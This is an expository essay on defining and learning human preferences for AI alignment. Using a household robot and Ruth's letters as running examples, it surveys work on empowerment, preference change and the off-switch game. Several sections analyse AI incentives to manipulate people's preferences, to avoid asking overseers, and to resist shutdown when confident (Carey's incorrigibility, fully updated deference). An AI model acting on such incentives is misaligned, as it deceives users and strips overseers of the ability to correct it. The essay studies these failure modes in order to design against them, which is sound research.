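Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't affect the original form of empowerment, which is calculated from the actions open to a person and their consequences, without a planner or a reward function. But this calculation assumes that she could make full use of every option. Heitzig and Potham correct this by modelling how she would act for each goal she might have. Such a model is a planner, so the theorem applies to their version.

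For example, suppose Ruth wins 40 per cent of her chess games when she tries to win and can always lose on purpose. These two goals contribute 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 to her power. Under the mirror-image planner, she plays to lose when she wants to win and plays to win when she wants to lose. She therefore never wins when she wants to, and loses only 60 per cent of the time when she wants to lose, so the two goals contribute 0.36. Both planners fit the games she has played, but they imply different amounts of power. The robot therefore needs to know how competent she is, even though it doesn't need to know which goal is hers.

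Measures of power also don't capture the relative importance of options. This matters little when the robot can clear a path, undo its mistakes and ask Ruth what she wants next, because she can then tell it her preference. Du and colleagues found that inferring the goal works better when there are few candidates and the right one is among them, and they suggest combining the two methods. A system whose decisions permanently close off some futures to keep others open can't rely on counting options, because it needs to know which ones people care about.

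## Learning the target once or continuing to learn

What people care about changes over time. Suppose the robot studies Ruth in March and concludes that she wants her armchair by the stove. In June she asks it to move the chair to the window. She may have preferred the window all along without mentioning it, or she may have changed her mind in May. A robot that serves her current preferences would move the chair in either case, but many proposed systems would treat the two cases differently.

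One-time learning fixes the target as the preferences someone holds at one moment, so later changes in those preferences don't alter it. Two quite different robots fit this description. One gathers all its evidence in March and never revises its conclusions, so it ignores the request in June. The other keeps gathering evidence, but uses all of it to work out what Ruth preferred in March. If she says she never liked the chair by the stove, it corrects its estimate and moves the chair. If she says she has changed her mind, it takes her new preference into account only if in March she wanted it to respect such changes.

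Designers have little reason to stop a robot from gathering evidence about a person's preferences, since it would then keep any mistakes it had already made. It is harder to decide whether the robot should learn what the person preferred at one fixed time or track their preferences as they change.

### Where the main proposals stand

*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of a machine that has to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine could study the writer and revise its guesses for years, but the contents of the envelope would stay the same. In Bostrom's words, learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

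| Proposal | Moment that fixes the target | What later evidence can change |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey's value learner | Whatever the designer's rule for evidence specifies | The probability of each candidate utility function |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | When the extrapolation starts from people's actual minds | The prediction of what they would want on reflection |
| Armstrong's synthesis | When people make the comparisons, or would make them if asked | The estimate of those comparisons and their weights |
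| Kosoy's protocol | Before the AI begins to influence its user | The estimate of the user's policy and goal |

Dewey's formula is compatible with either approach. Under his rule $P(U \mid h)$, Ruth's request in June could count as evidence about her utility function in March, or the right utility function could be the one she holds in June.

The other three proposals fix a starting point, but they don't freeze every opinion people hold then. Yudkowsky's extrapolation predicts how people's views would develop. Kosoy's protocol uses a person's whole policy, which includes how she would respond to arguments she hasn't heard yet. How much later change a fixed starting point excludes therefore depends on what the definition counts as a preference. Petersen's example is Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. We could say that Scrooge gave up the goal of hoarding wealth and adopted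 that of spreading good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and had been wrong about how to achieve it. If the second description is right, a robot that fixed its target before the ghosts arrived could still serve the reformed Scrooge.

### Changing people to make them easier to please

If a robot serves whatever Ruth comes to prefer, it can raise its score by changing her preferences as well as by changing the kitchen. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, criticises his own 2001 proposal on these grounds. He had suggested that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward, but later saw that such a system might alter people so that they express more happiness.

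Hibbard's remedy is to judge future outcomes by people's present values. The system first learns a detailed model of human society. To evaluate a possible future, it lets a simulated person from the present explore a simulation of that future and rate it from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot talked Ruth into loving an empty kitchen. The later Ruth might rate it 0.9, but the system would use only the present Ruth's rating, which might be 0.1. He also fixes the list of people whose ratings count. Otherwise the system could raise the average rating by creating easily satisfied people.

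Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn the problem into a formal model. A person's cognitive state at time $t$, written $\theta_t$, includes everything that affects how they evaluate what happens, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two possible objectives for an AI are

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

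The left-hand sum evaluates each step using the person's state at that step, while the right-hand sum uses their starting state for every step.

In one of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates seeing more at 100. Suppose that the AI acts ten times and that showing him nothing always scores 0.

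| Whose evaluation counts | Show conspiracies every time | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

Only the evaluation at the start gives the AI a reason to leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use the evaluation at each step, because their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and people click according to their current state. A system with this objective can learn to manipulate people without having that as an explicit goal, because the way their preferences respond to its actions is part of the environment it learns about.

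### Avoiding the answer

A value learner can also interfere with its own learning. Armstrong called this motivated value selection in 2015 and illustrated it with an agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which utility function is right.

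If the agent judges the future by its present values, it won't ask, for the same reason the drone never asked where its owner was. Dewey's rule avoids this mistake. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, because the agent will then do whichever thing turns out to be right, while not asking is worth only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

But suppose the agent has already worked out that the programmer would say "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because it would lead to one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values remain evenly split until someone gives it the answer. So it doesn't ask, and it kills three people. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to be told "cake".

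Armstrong's remedy begins with a property of ordinary evidence. People who know that tomorrow's newspaper will convince them of something should believe it today. For values, the corresponding condition is that for every action $a$ and utility function $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is correct} \mid a)\big] = P(u \text{ is correct}).$$

The agent may expect to learn a lot, but its actions can't shift its values in a direction it can predict. For example, if it expected to hear "cake", it would already value cake.

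This condition isn't strong enough. Suppose the agent will be able to make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will make three of the easier thing, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the harder option is right, and it will make one unit, worth 1. It therefore avoids asking, even though the probability of each utility function would still average one half. Armstrong concludes that the condition must also hold given any fact, including the fact that cakes are easy to make. He isn't sure how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger condition, or whether it is too strict to be useful.

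### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child will adopt whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker scores 10 if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor scores 1 if medicine is the goal. The child knows the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child also loses 1 point for asking the mother.

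| Goal used to score the choice | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 9 | 10 |
| Medicine | 0 | 1 |
| The goal the child adopts after asking | 9 | 1 |

Asking the mother is worse by either fixed goal, yet a child who maximises the last row asks her. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable, because the learner's actions can push the result in a direction it expects. Learning is unriggable if the expected reward function after learning,

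$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the learner could follow.

An unriggable learner may still cheat. Suppose a coin decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the goals, so that if it plays white, its goal is for black to win. The probability of each goal is one half whether it swaps them or not. But the program gains from swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

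A stronger property rules this out. Learning is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ is the environment, meaning the rules by which the world responds to the learner. The environment determines which reward function is right, or how likely each one is, and the learner only finds out which environment it is in. If the parents are certain to agree, for example, the child can learn the answer from either of them but can't choose it. Bostrom's version of value learning splits the problem in a similar way, but his description of a world includes what the agent has done in it. The designer's rule for going from worlds to utility functions therefore prevents influence only if it relies on facts the agent can't change.

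Armstrong and colleagues trained learners on a small grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. In one experiment, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but the learner avoided them, kept its goals evenly split, and went straight for the money. It calculated the value of this as 4.9, but the value was −0.1 under the reward function the parents would have given it.

A learner that used a counterfactual did better, scoring 0.9. Its goal depended on what it would have heard if it had followed a policy its designers chose beforehand. In another envelope example, which Armstrong and colleagues use to explain the method, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function people will put in the envelope an hour from now can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing this if it is told to maximise the reward function they would have put there if nobody had switched the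 agent on.

Fixing the target at a past moment is therefore only one way to make learning uninfluenceable. Another is to make the target whatever Ruth would have come to prefer by June if the robot had stayed in its box. This lets her preferences change without giving the robot a reason to change them. But over several years, the hypothetical Ruth might have a fall, move to a care home and lose interest in her kitchen, while the real Ruth still lives at home with the robot. The robot would then follow the hypothetical Ruth's preferences instead of the real Ruth's.

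### What a fixed moment shuts out

Suppose Ruth decides in September that she has kept the letters long enough and starts putting them in the recycling. A robot that serves the preferences she had in March may take the letters out and hide them. If it had expected her decision, it might have tried to prevent it by keeping away the friend who encouraged her to let go of the past. Fixing the target to her preferences at one moment means the robot can't gain by changing the target, but it can still gain by influencing Ruth if her new preferences would lead her to act against her old ones.

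Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, and it judges everything by his initial state, it will show him more of them forever. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants at the start of his treatment. If he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking then, the chatbot may encourage them, although he would otherwise have come to question them.

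Hibbard makes the same argument about humanity. He writes that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve their old values, just as nobody today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. A definition based on predicting how people would respond to new arguments can partly address this concern. It works less well for moral change that comes from new generations, since a child born next year has no policy for the system to study now.

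The definition may also be wrong. If the designers' rule counts every habit as a preference, more evidence will only make the robot surer that Martin wants to smoke. He could ask the designers to correct the rule, but a robot confident in its target has a reason to stop them.

In Hibbard's solution, the system judges the future by people's current values but relearns those values at regular intervals, perhaps at every step. Its design requires these updates whether or not its current utility function favours them. This avoids locking in one set of values permanently, but a robot that took the updates into account when planning would have a reason to keep Ruth as she is, so that the next update changed nothing.

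Armstrong's 2015 design, called value-change indifference, deals with this incentive by compensating the agent. When the agent switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, its score becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{switch}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no switch}],$$

plus constants from earlier switches. If the robot expected to score 10 by keeping its old goal and expects 4 by pursuing the new one, it gets the new score minus 4 plus 10. It therefore expects 10 either way and gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the change.

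Indifference also means that the robot doesn't value its ability to learn. It might dismantle the equipment that delivers its updates if it needed the parts. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. For example, a robot that cares only about clean floors today might burn Ruth's letters to dry the floor slightly faster, even if it knew that tomorrow's update would make it care about the letters. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of the design and leaves open how to ensure that the agent ends up with good values.

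### Why uncertainty doesn't keep the switch working

If the robot is unsure what Ruth wants, perhaps it will let her correct it even if it wasn't specially designed to. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives the best-known argument for this. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out that the human knows how much the action is worth to her, while the robot has only a probability distribution over that value, $U_a$.

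If the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)]$ to the robot, because she will allow the action when it is good for her and stop it when it isn't. This can't be less than $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$, the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

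But people make mistakes. Suppose the robot wants to rearrange Ruth's larder, and doing so is worth 10 to her if the robot has understood her and −10 if it hasn't. Ruth makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time. If the robot has understood her with probability $p$, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and waiting for Ruth to decide is worth $10(p + 0.9 - 1)$.

| Probability that the robot has understood Ruth | Value of acting at once | Value of letting Ruth decide |
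|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |

The robot defers to Ruth only while it considers her decision more reliable than its own. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result in a version where the human signals her preference first. The robot never disables its off switch if she is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, though, because in the last row the robot still has some doubt and acts anyway.

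In most cases this is what designers want. A robot that understands Ruth's larder very well shouldn't stop every time she misreads a label. But it might be confident and wrong. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives counterexamples in which a mistake in the designers' model of possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose none of the candidate utility functions in Ruth's robot places any value on old paper. As the robot learns, it becomes certain that throwing out her letters is good for her. When she reaches for the switch, it can only explain this as a mistake.

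Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference arises even if the robot begins very uncertain about its target. The robot defers to Ruth because she knows something about the target that it doesn't. But it would do better still by learning this and then acting without her supervision. Once it has learned everything it can, her decision to switch it off gives it no new information. It may also foresee this from the start and avoid being switched off today so that it can act on what it learns later.

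The robot's eventual independence may do Ruth no harm if its rule for learning from her is correct, but if the rule is wrong, the robot will become equally independent while pursuing the wrong target, like the AI that was unsure only which colour of paperclips people liked. A target that follows Ruth's changing preferences would give the robot something new to learn each year, so it might defer to her for longer. But the robot could reduce its uncertainty by making her more predictable, and it would still interpret what it learned by the same rule.

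### Judging a life by changing standards

Carroll and colleagues looked for an objective that avoids both lock-in and harmful influence. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because before he comes to believe conspiracy theories, he wants the AI never to show them to him, and afterwards he wants it always to show them.

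Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers that seem to show the AI corrupting Bob's real, original preferences could also describe a case where its influence looks desirable. For example, Bob might start with a prejudice against foreigners, and the AI might introduce him to some, after which he is glad to know them. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat both cases the same way, so at least some of the information about which changes are legitimate must come from outside the model.

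Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life. His initial preferences favour helping him become one, but his later preferences count against it. Neither set of preferences is obviously the right one to judge by, even though the AI hasn't deceived anyone.

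They compare eight notions of alignment for such cases, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. All eight have serious flaws. Some encourage influence that people wouldn't want, while others are so cautious that in many settings the AI can only do nothing. Changing how far ahead the AI plans helps only partly. Under weak conditions, an AI that judges each step by the person's current state will always have incentives to influence them if it plans far enough ahead. A shorter horizon can create different incentives.

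A ninth notion might still succeed, but the failures make it less likely that designers can avoid the problem by choosing the right moment or averaging over several moments. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of which preferences count, people manage to help friends whose preferences change. A robot could perhaps learn to make similarly acceptable compromises, but designers would then be relying on its judgement instead of the definition they had hoped for.

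### When refining one's values pays

So far, changes in preference have mostly looked like a problem for the robot. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) ask when people themselves should expect to benefit from thinking more about what they value. They model this thinking as dividing a broad option into more specific ones. For example, Ruth might start with the option "tidy the kitchen" and then split it into tidying around the letters and tidying them away.

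Suppose she values tidying the kitchen at 5. She thinks that one version of it is worth 8 and the other is worth 2, but doesn't yet know which is which. If she leaves the choice to chance, she gets 5 on average. If she thinks about it first, she can choose the version worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that such refinement has positive expected value under three conditions:

- Her present value for the option equals what she expects its value to be after reflection.
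- She is genuinely uncertain about the outcome, so the specific versions almost certainly differ in value.
- Thinking about it costs nothing.

If each round of thinking does involve some loss, and each brings a smaller gain than the last, she should stop when the next round's expected gain is less than the loss. With expected gains of 3, 1 and 0.4 and a loss of 0.5 per round, she should stop after two rounds, for an expected net gain of 3.

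Refining preferences can also end a conflict. In one example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and see no way to share it that is better than fighting over it. After some thought, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. A system that had fixed its target before they realised this, using only the preferences they could state then, might have cut the orange in half.

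These results support continuing to learn, but only about one kind of change. London and Mohseni distinguish refinement from transformative experiences, which may give someone new values. Refinement makes what a person already endorses more specific, so a definition that goes deep enough could include its results in a target fixed in March. The two may also be hard to tell apart in practice, as with Scrooge.

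Their first condition resembles Armstrong's requirement that an agent can't foresee which way its values will move. Ruth's reflection meets the condition if she has no idea which version of tidying she will prefer. It doesn't meet the condition if she knows that the robot has chosen what she reads to make her prefer an empty table. If she doesn't know this, she may still expect to gain from reflection, so the theorem can't protect her from a robot that secretly steers her reflection.

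### Preferences about one's own future changes

People care about how they change as well as what they want now. If someone had asked Ruth in March, she would probably have said that the robot should move the chair whenever she asks, and that it should respect her decision if she ever wanted to throw out the letters. Her target can include these preferences, so the robot would follow her later wishes even though the target was fixed in March, much as a will can leave a decision to whoever is alive at the time.

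She could add conditions, such as that the robot mustn't lie to her or isolate her from friends. This is better than a general theory of which changes are legitimate, because the standard is her own. But most people have no detailed views about which changes they would accept, so the robot would have to extend a few vague views to situations they never considered.

The robot could also satisfy Ruth's conditions while steering her preferences. Suppose two honest books about old age would each change what she wants, and the robot can predict how. The first would leave her content with a bare room, and the second would make her want to fill the house with visitors. If the robot's score depends on how well it satisfies her later preferences, it has a reason to lend her the first book, because a bare room is easier to provide. Ruth could forbid this too, but only if she thinks of it. A general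 rule against choosing information for its effect on her preferences would make it hard for the robot to recommend any book.

Preferences about change can also cause lock-in. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order a burger. Her earlier preference explicitly covers this situation, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant should order the burger. The case of a man called Bob is worse, because each version of him has a view about the other. The original Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them, while the Bob who believes in them wants to see them even if he stops believing. If the AI learns his preferences at the wrong time, his views about future change will strengthen the lock-in.

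Where people are open to change and have reasonable views about it, including those views in the target removes much of the objection to learning it at one fixed moment. But this can't correct a mistaken definition of preference, because the robot uses the same definition to infer Martin's preferences about his future as it does to infer his preferences about cigarettes. If the definition counts only what he does, the target will leave out his wish to stop wanting to smoke.

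## Whether preference is the right thing to define

Even if designers had a definition that returned Ruth's preferences without error, and knew when to apply it, some critics think a robot built on it would still miss much of what matters to her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this case against what they call the preferentist approach, which holds that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They dispute all three claims. They still want AI systems to learn people's preferences, but as evidence about values and not as the target.

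### What a ranking leaves out

A preference, in the formal sense, only ranks one option above another. Philosophers call such a concept thin. Thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, both describe and evaluate a thing.

Ruth ranks the kitchen with the letters above the kitchen without them. She might do so because she promised her husband to keep them, or because she means to write a family history. The robot offers to scan the letters and recycle the paper. She could write the history from the scans, but recycling the paper would break the promise, and her ranking of the two kitchens doesn't show which reason is hers.

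A defender can answer that a complete ranking would also cover the kitchen with the scans. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people have such a ranking. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values as needed, so a system has to learn Ruth's reasons to extend her preferences to new cases in ways she would endorse. Sotala made a similar complaint about black-box preferences.

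They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. Ruth first evaluates the scanning offer in several separate ways, such as how well it keeps her promise and how much it helps her book. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, as far as she can. Finally, she acts on the result. Her preference is the result of the weighing, and it may differ in another situation even if her values stay the same.

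The evaluations can themselves be complicated. Judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may have learned roughly what words like "helpful" mean, and that researchers could build this knowledge into a more structured model of human decisions.

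### Values that resist comparison

Sometimes a person cannot weigh her values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two options, even though she doesn't consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap, and the values in conflict are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both.

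A small improvement shows the difference between a gap and a tie. If the two countries were exactly as good as each other, an extra £100 a year for moving would decide the matter. If she can't compare them, the £100 makes no difference. No single utility function can represent this, because

$$u(\text{move}) = u(\text{stay}) \;\text{ and }\; u(\text{move} + £100) > u(\text{move}) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{move} + £100) > u(\text{stay}).$$

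An assistant that assigned her a utility function anyway would steer her towards one of the countries, even though she has not formed a preference between them.

The usual argument for closing such gaps is that other people could exploit them. Suppose she has an offer to move with the extra £100. A trader proposes that she stay instead, and she agrees, since she doesn't prefer moving. He then proposes that she move without the £100, and she agrees again. She has lost £100 a year for nothing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that she can prevent this simply by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the last swap and keep her gap without being exploited.

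Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality doesn't require anyone to maximise expected utility. They add that the calculation is too hard to carry out for many utility functions, and that the theory doesn't specify which ends to pursue, so a miser and a nurse can both satisfy its axioms.

They even see a use for gaps in machines. Suppose a household robot earns 0.9 for an hour of dusting and 0.5 for an hour of cooking, and maximises its total over the week. It then has a reason to persuade Ruth to ask for more dusting. If its preferences had a gap between any two sequences of instructions, it would still do each job as well as it could but wouldn't care which jobs she set. They admit that nobody knows how to train this into a system at scale.

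### Asking for a price and asking for a choice

The objections so far have been that a ranking contains too little information or is incomplete. Experiments on gambling suggest that the ranking can also depend on how somebody asks for it. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered pairs of bets to 261 male undergraduates in three experiments. One bet in each pair was likely to win a small amount, and the other was less likely to win a large one. The subjects chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later priced each bet separately.

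Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs of bets. The safer bet had a 97 per cent chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier one had a 31 per cent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The two bets are worth nearly the same on average, $3.85 and about $3.93. When students chose the safer bet of a pair, they often put a higher price on the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had priced each of these bets three times:

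| Bet | Average return | His three bids |
|---|---|---|
| 35 in 36 chance to win 400 points, otherwise lose 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |
| 11 in 36 chance to win 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |

He also chose between the two bets three times and took the first each time. Random error is a poor explanation, because he was consistent within each method and the two methods gave opposite rankings. If he had treated his bids as real prices, a trader could have sold him the second bet for 500 points, exchanged it for the first, and bought that back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 100 fewer points.

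Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, whereas someone choosing between bets has no natural starting point. The amount to win therefore dominates prices but not choices. They added that "one need not call this behavior irrational". *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among gamblers in a casino, both for bets that lose money on average and for bets that gain. In later work by Slovic, most people who had reversed their preference stood by both answers after he pointed out the inconsistency.

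A value learner would infer opposite preferences from the student's prices and from his choices, much as the two drones disagreed about the customer who was trying to give up pastries. But the bets were almost equal in value, so the experiments show that the method of asking can decide which of two close options a person seems to prefer, not that Ruth's attachment to her letters began when the robot asked about it.

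### Governing how preferences form

If questions help make preferences, a system that talks to people every day will help make many of them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from this point and describes preferences as layered. Martin, for instance, craves a cigarette, plans to cut down by Friday, sees himself as someone who keeps his word, and values his health. These layers change at different speeds, and tools, other people and the wording of questions all affect them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor gives the chance of survival instead of the equivalent chance of death. Kanwal and Tran also report that making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the original ones were weak or uncertain, which fits the case of the near-equal bets.

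They treat alignment as a control problem, in which the thing to control is the AI's influence. If $w_t$ is the state of the world, $\theta_t$ the person's layered preferences, and $a_t$ what the AI does, a simple way to write the idea is

$$w_{t+1} = f(w_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = g(\theta_t, w_t, a_t).$$

In the usual design, the AI chooses actions so that the world satisfies a person's values, $\theta$. Kanwal and Tran would also restrict how $\theta$ changes over time. They argue that her values should stay coherent, rest on sound beliefs, and be ones she endorses on reflection. The AI should influence her only within limits that exclude manipulation, and where the right course is uncertain, it should leave her with more power over her life.

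These conditions address a danger that a system that only satisfies preferences ignores, but they still require a definition of preference. To check whether Martin endorses a change on reflection, the system has to know what he would want his preferences to be. Designers would need to define that, as well as manipulation.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead aim to meet the standards that suit its social role, as a good translator or doctor does. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They describe this assistant as one that doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When she finds a choice hard, it helps her make an informed decision without taking a side. It understands that her values can take priority over her immediate request, and it lets those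 values change without manipulating her. It refuses to harm others for her.

They think developers already train systems this way but describe it as matching preferences. When a company pays people to compare two answers from a language model, it asks which answer is more helpful or less harmful. A rater can judge an answer helpful without having any use for it. On this reading, the comparisons are evidence about a standard, not about what the raters want for themselves.

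For systems that affect many people, the standards should come from negotiation rather than from adding up preferences. Suppose most users would enjoy stories that copy a living author's work. Adding up their enjoyment might favour allowing such stories, while an agreed standard could give the author a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such rules more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. They also doubt that any company or government able to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially would have an incentive to do so. Where people haven't actually agreed, they suggest using the standards that people would agree to if they bargained.

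### What alignment papers mean by "values"

In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes the assumption, common in the field, that a machine aligned with people's preferences is thereby aligned with their values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this assumption is. They began with four influential papers on training AI with human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept 94 in which values were a central concern, and two of the researchers read each one.

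| Feature of the papers | Share |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Use preferences in place of values | 82% |
| Base values on principles | 9% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use some form of utility maximisation | 87% |
| Don't specify whose values to follow | 91% |

The sample favours this result because all four starting papers train systems on people's comparisons or ratings, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into these methods. The readers also disagreed fairly often. They agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper uses preferences or principles, but only 75 per cent of the time on whether it defines values, and about half the time on whether it treats values as fixed.

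McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) carried out a broader review in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They reviewed 172 papers from a broad database search and from the bibliographies of the papers they found, and analysed 85 of them in full. They found the definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow", even though they had set out to include only papers that attempted a definition. The search stopped in November 2023, and one person did all the coding. Their own definition treats alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, which has to express abstract values in particular situations and balance the demands of different groups.

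The two reviews show that many researchers adopt preference as the target, or leave the target vague, without arguing for that choice. They don't show that preference is the wrong target, and a supporter of the strategy could take their findings as a reason to work harder on the definition.

### In defence of preference

Kosoy doesn't consider expected utility a problem for her theory. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she treats results such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as evidence for expected utility, not proof, so an attack on one axiom doesn't refute it. She keeps it mainly because it supports so much other work, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory. She would take an objection seriously if it came with a demonstrably better theory or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve. She acknowledges useful departures, such as a bargaining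 rule that maximises the product of several people's expected utilities. She says these came from work on particular problems and can be restated in the standard form.

The robot with no preference about its instructions is an attempt at the kind of concrete case she asks for. The example isn't decisive, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that other designs might remove the same incentive, for instance by carefully balancing the rewards for different tasks.

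Kosoy's defence seems stronger for ideal agents than for people. She suspects that much of the research on human irrationality doesn't replicate, and she also replied that people change their irrational behaviour when they learn of it. Preference reversal counts against both claims, since it appeared again in the casino and most people kept both answers.

Another reply is that gaps call for a better definition of preference and not for a different notion. A definition could return a set of utility functions, $\mathcal{U}$, and count a person as preferring one outcome only if every function in the set agrees:

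$$x \succ y \iff u(x) > u(y) \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

For the woman choosing a country, one function might give most weight to freedom and the other to security.

| Outcome | Freedom first | Security first |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 3 |
| Move | 3 | 8 |
| Move, with £100 more a year | 3.1 | 8.1 |

The set ranks moving with the £100 above moving without it, and ranks neither against staying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations much like this one. Their three-step model of decisions could serve as a definition of preference based on mental states, alongside Sotala's and Armstrong's. They also suggest interpreting people's mistakes as sensible uses of limited thinking time, which would give more weight to what someone decides after long thought. They hope this avoids the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann found. It would do so by adding an assumption about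 how people plan, as the theorem requires. The two sides are therefore closer than the title "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" suggests.

A better definition still doesn't determine what the assistant should do when it finds a gap. It could toss a coin, do nothing, or explain both options and wait. If the woman has preferences about how others help her, the definition can return those too. If she has none, the designers need some standard of good assistance.

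But standards need definitions as well. An assistant that must respect Ruth's values has to identify them, and it can misread thick concepts as easily as thin ones. If designers write the standards out, they risk leaving some out, as with any list. If they train a system on people's judgements of what is appropriate, its standard becomes whatever those people would approve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that "value" can stand for many things, from instructions to interests. He argues that no method of learning from people avoids the moral question, because what people do and believe may be mistaken, and someone has to choose whom to learn from. This applies to learned norms as much as to learned preferences. And a system that follows the rules people would agree to has to predict what they would accept, which depends largely on what they want.

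Standards do have one practical advantage, which is that a rule such as "explain both options and wait" requires much less of a machine than a ranking of every possible future. The advantage shrinks as designers give the machine wider powers, because it will meet more situations for which nobody has agreed on a rule.

### People who stop wanting what they can't have

Ruth used to swim in the sea every summer. When the bus to the coast stopped running, she missed swimming for a year. The robot could now arrange a lift, but she no longer wants to go. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have written about preferences that adapt in this way to what is available.

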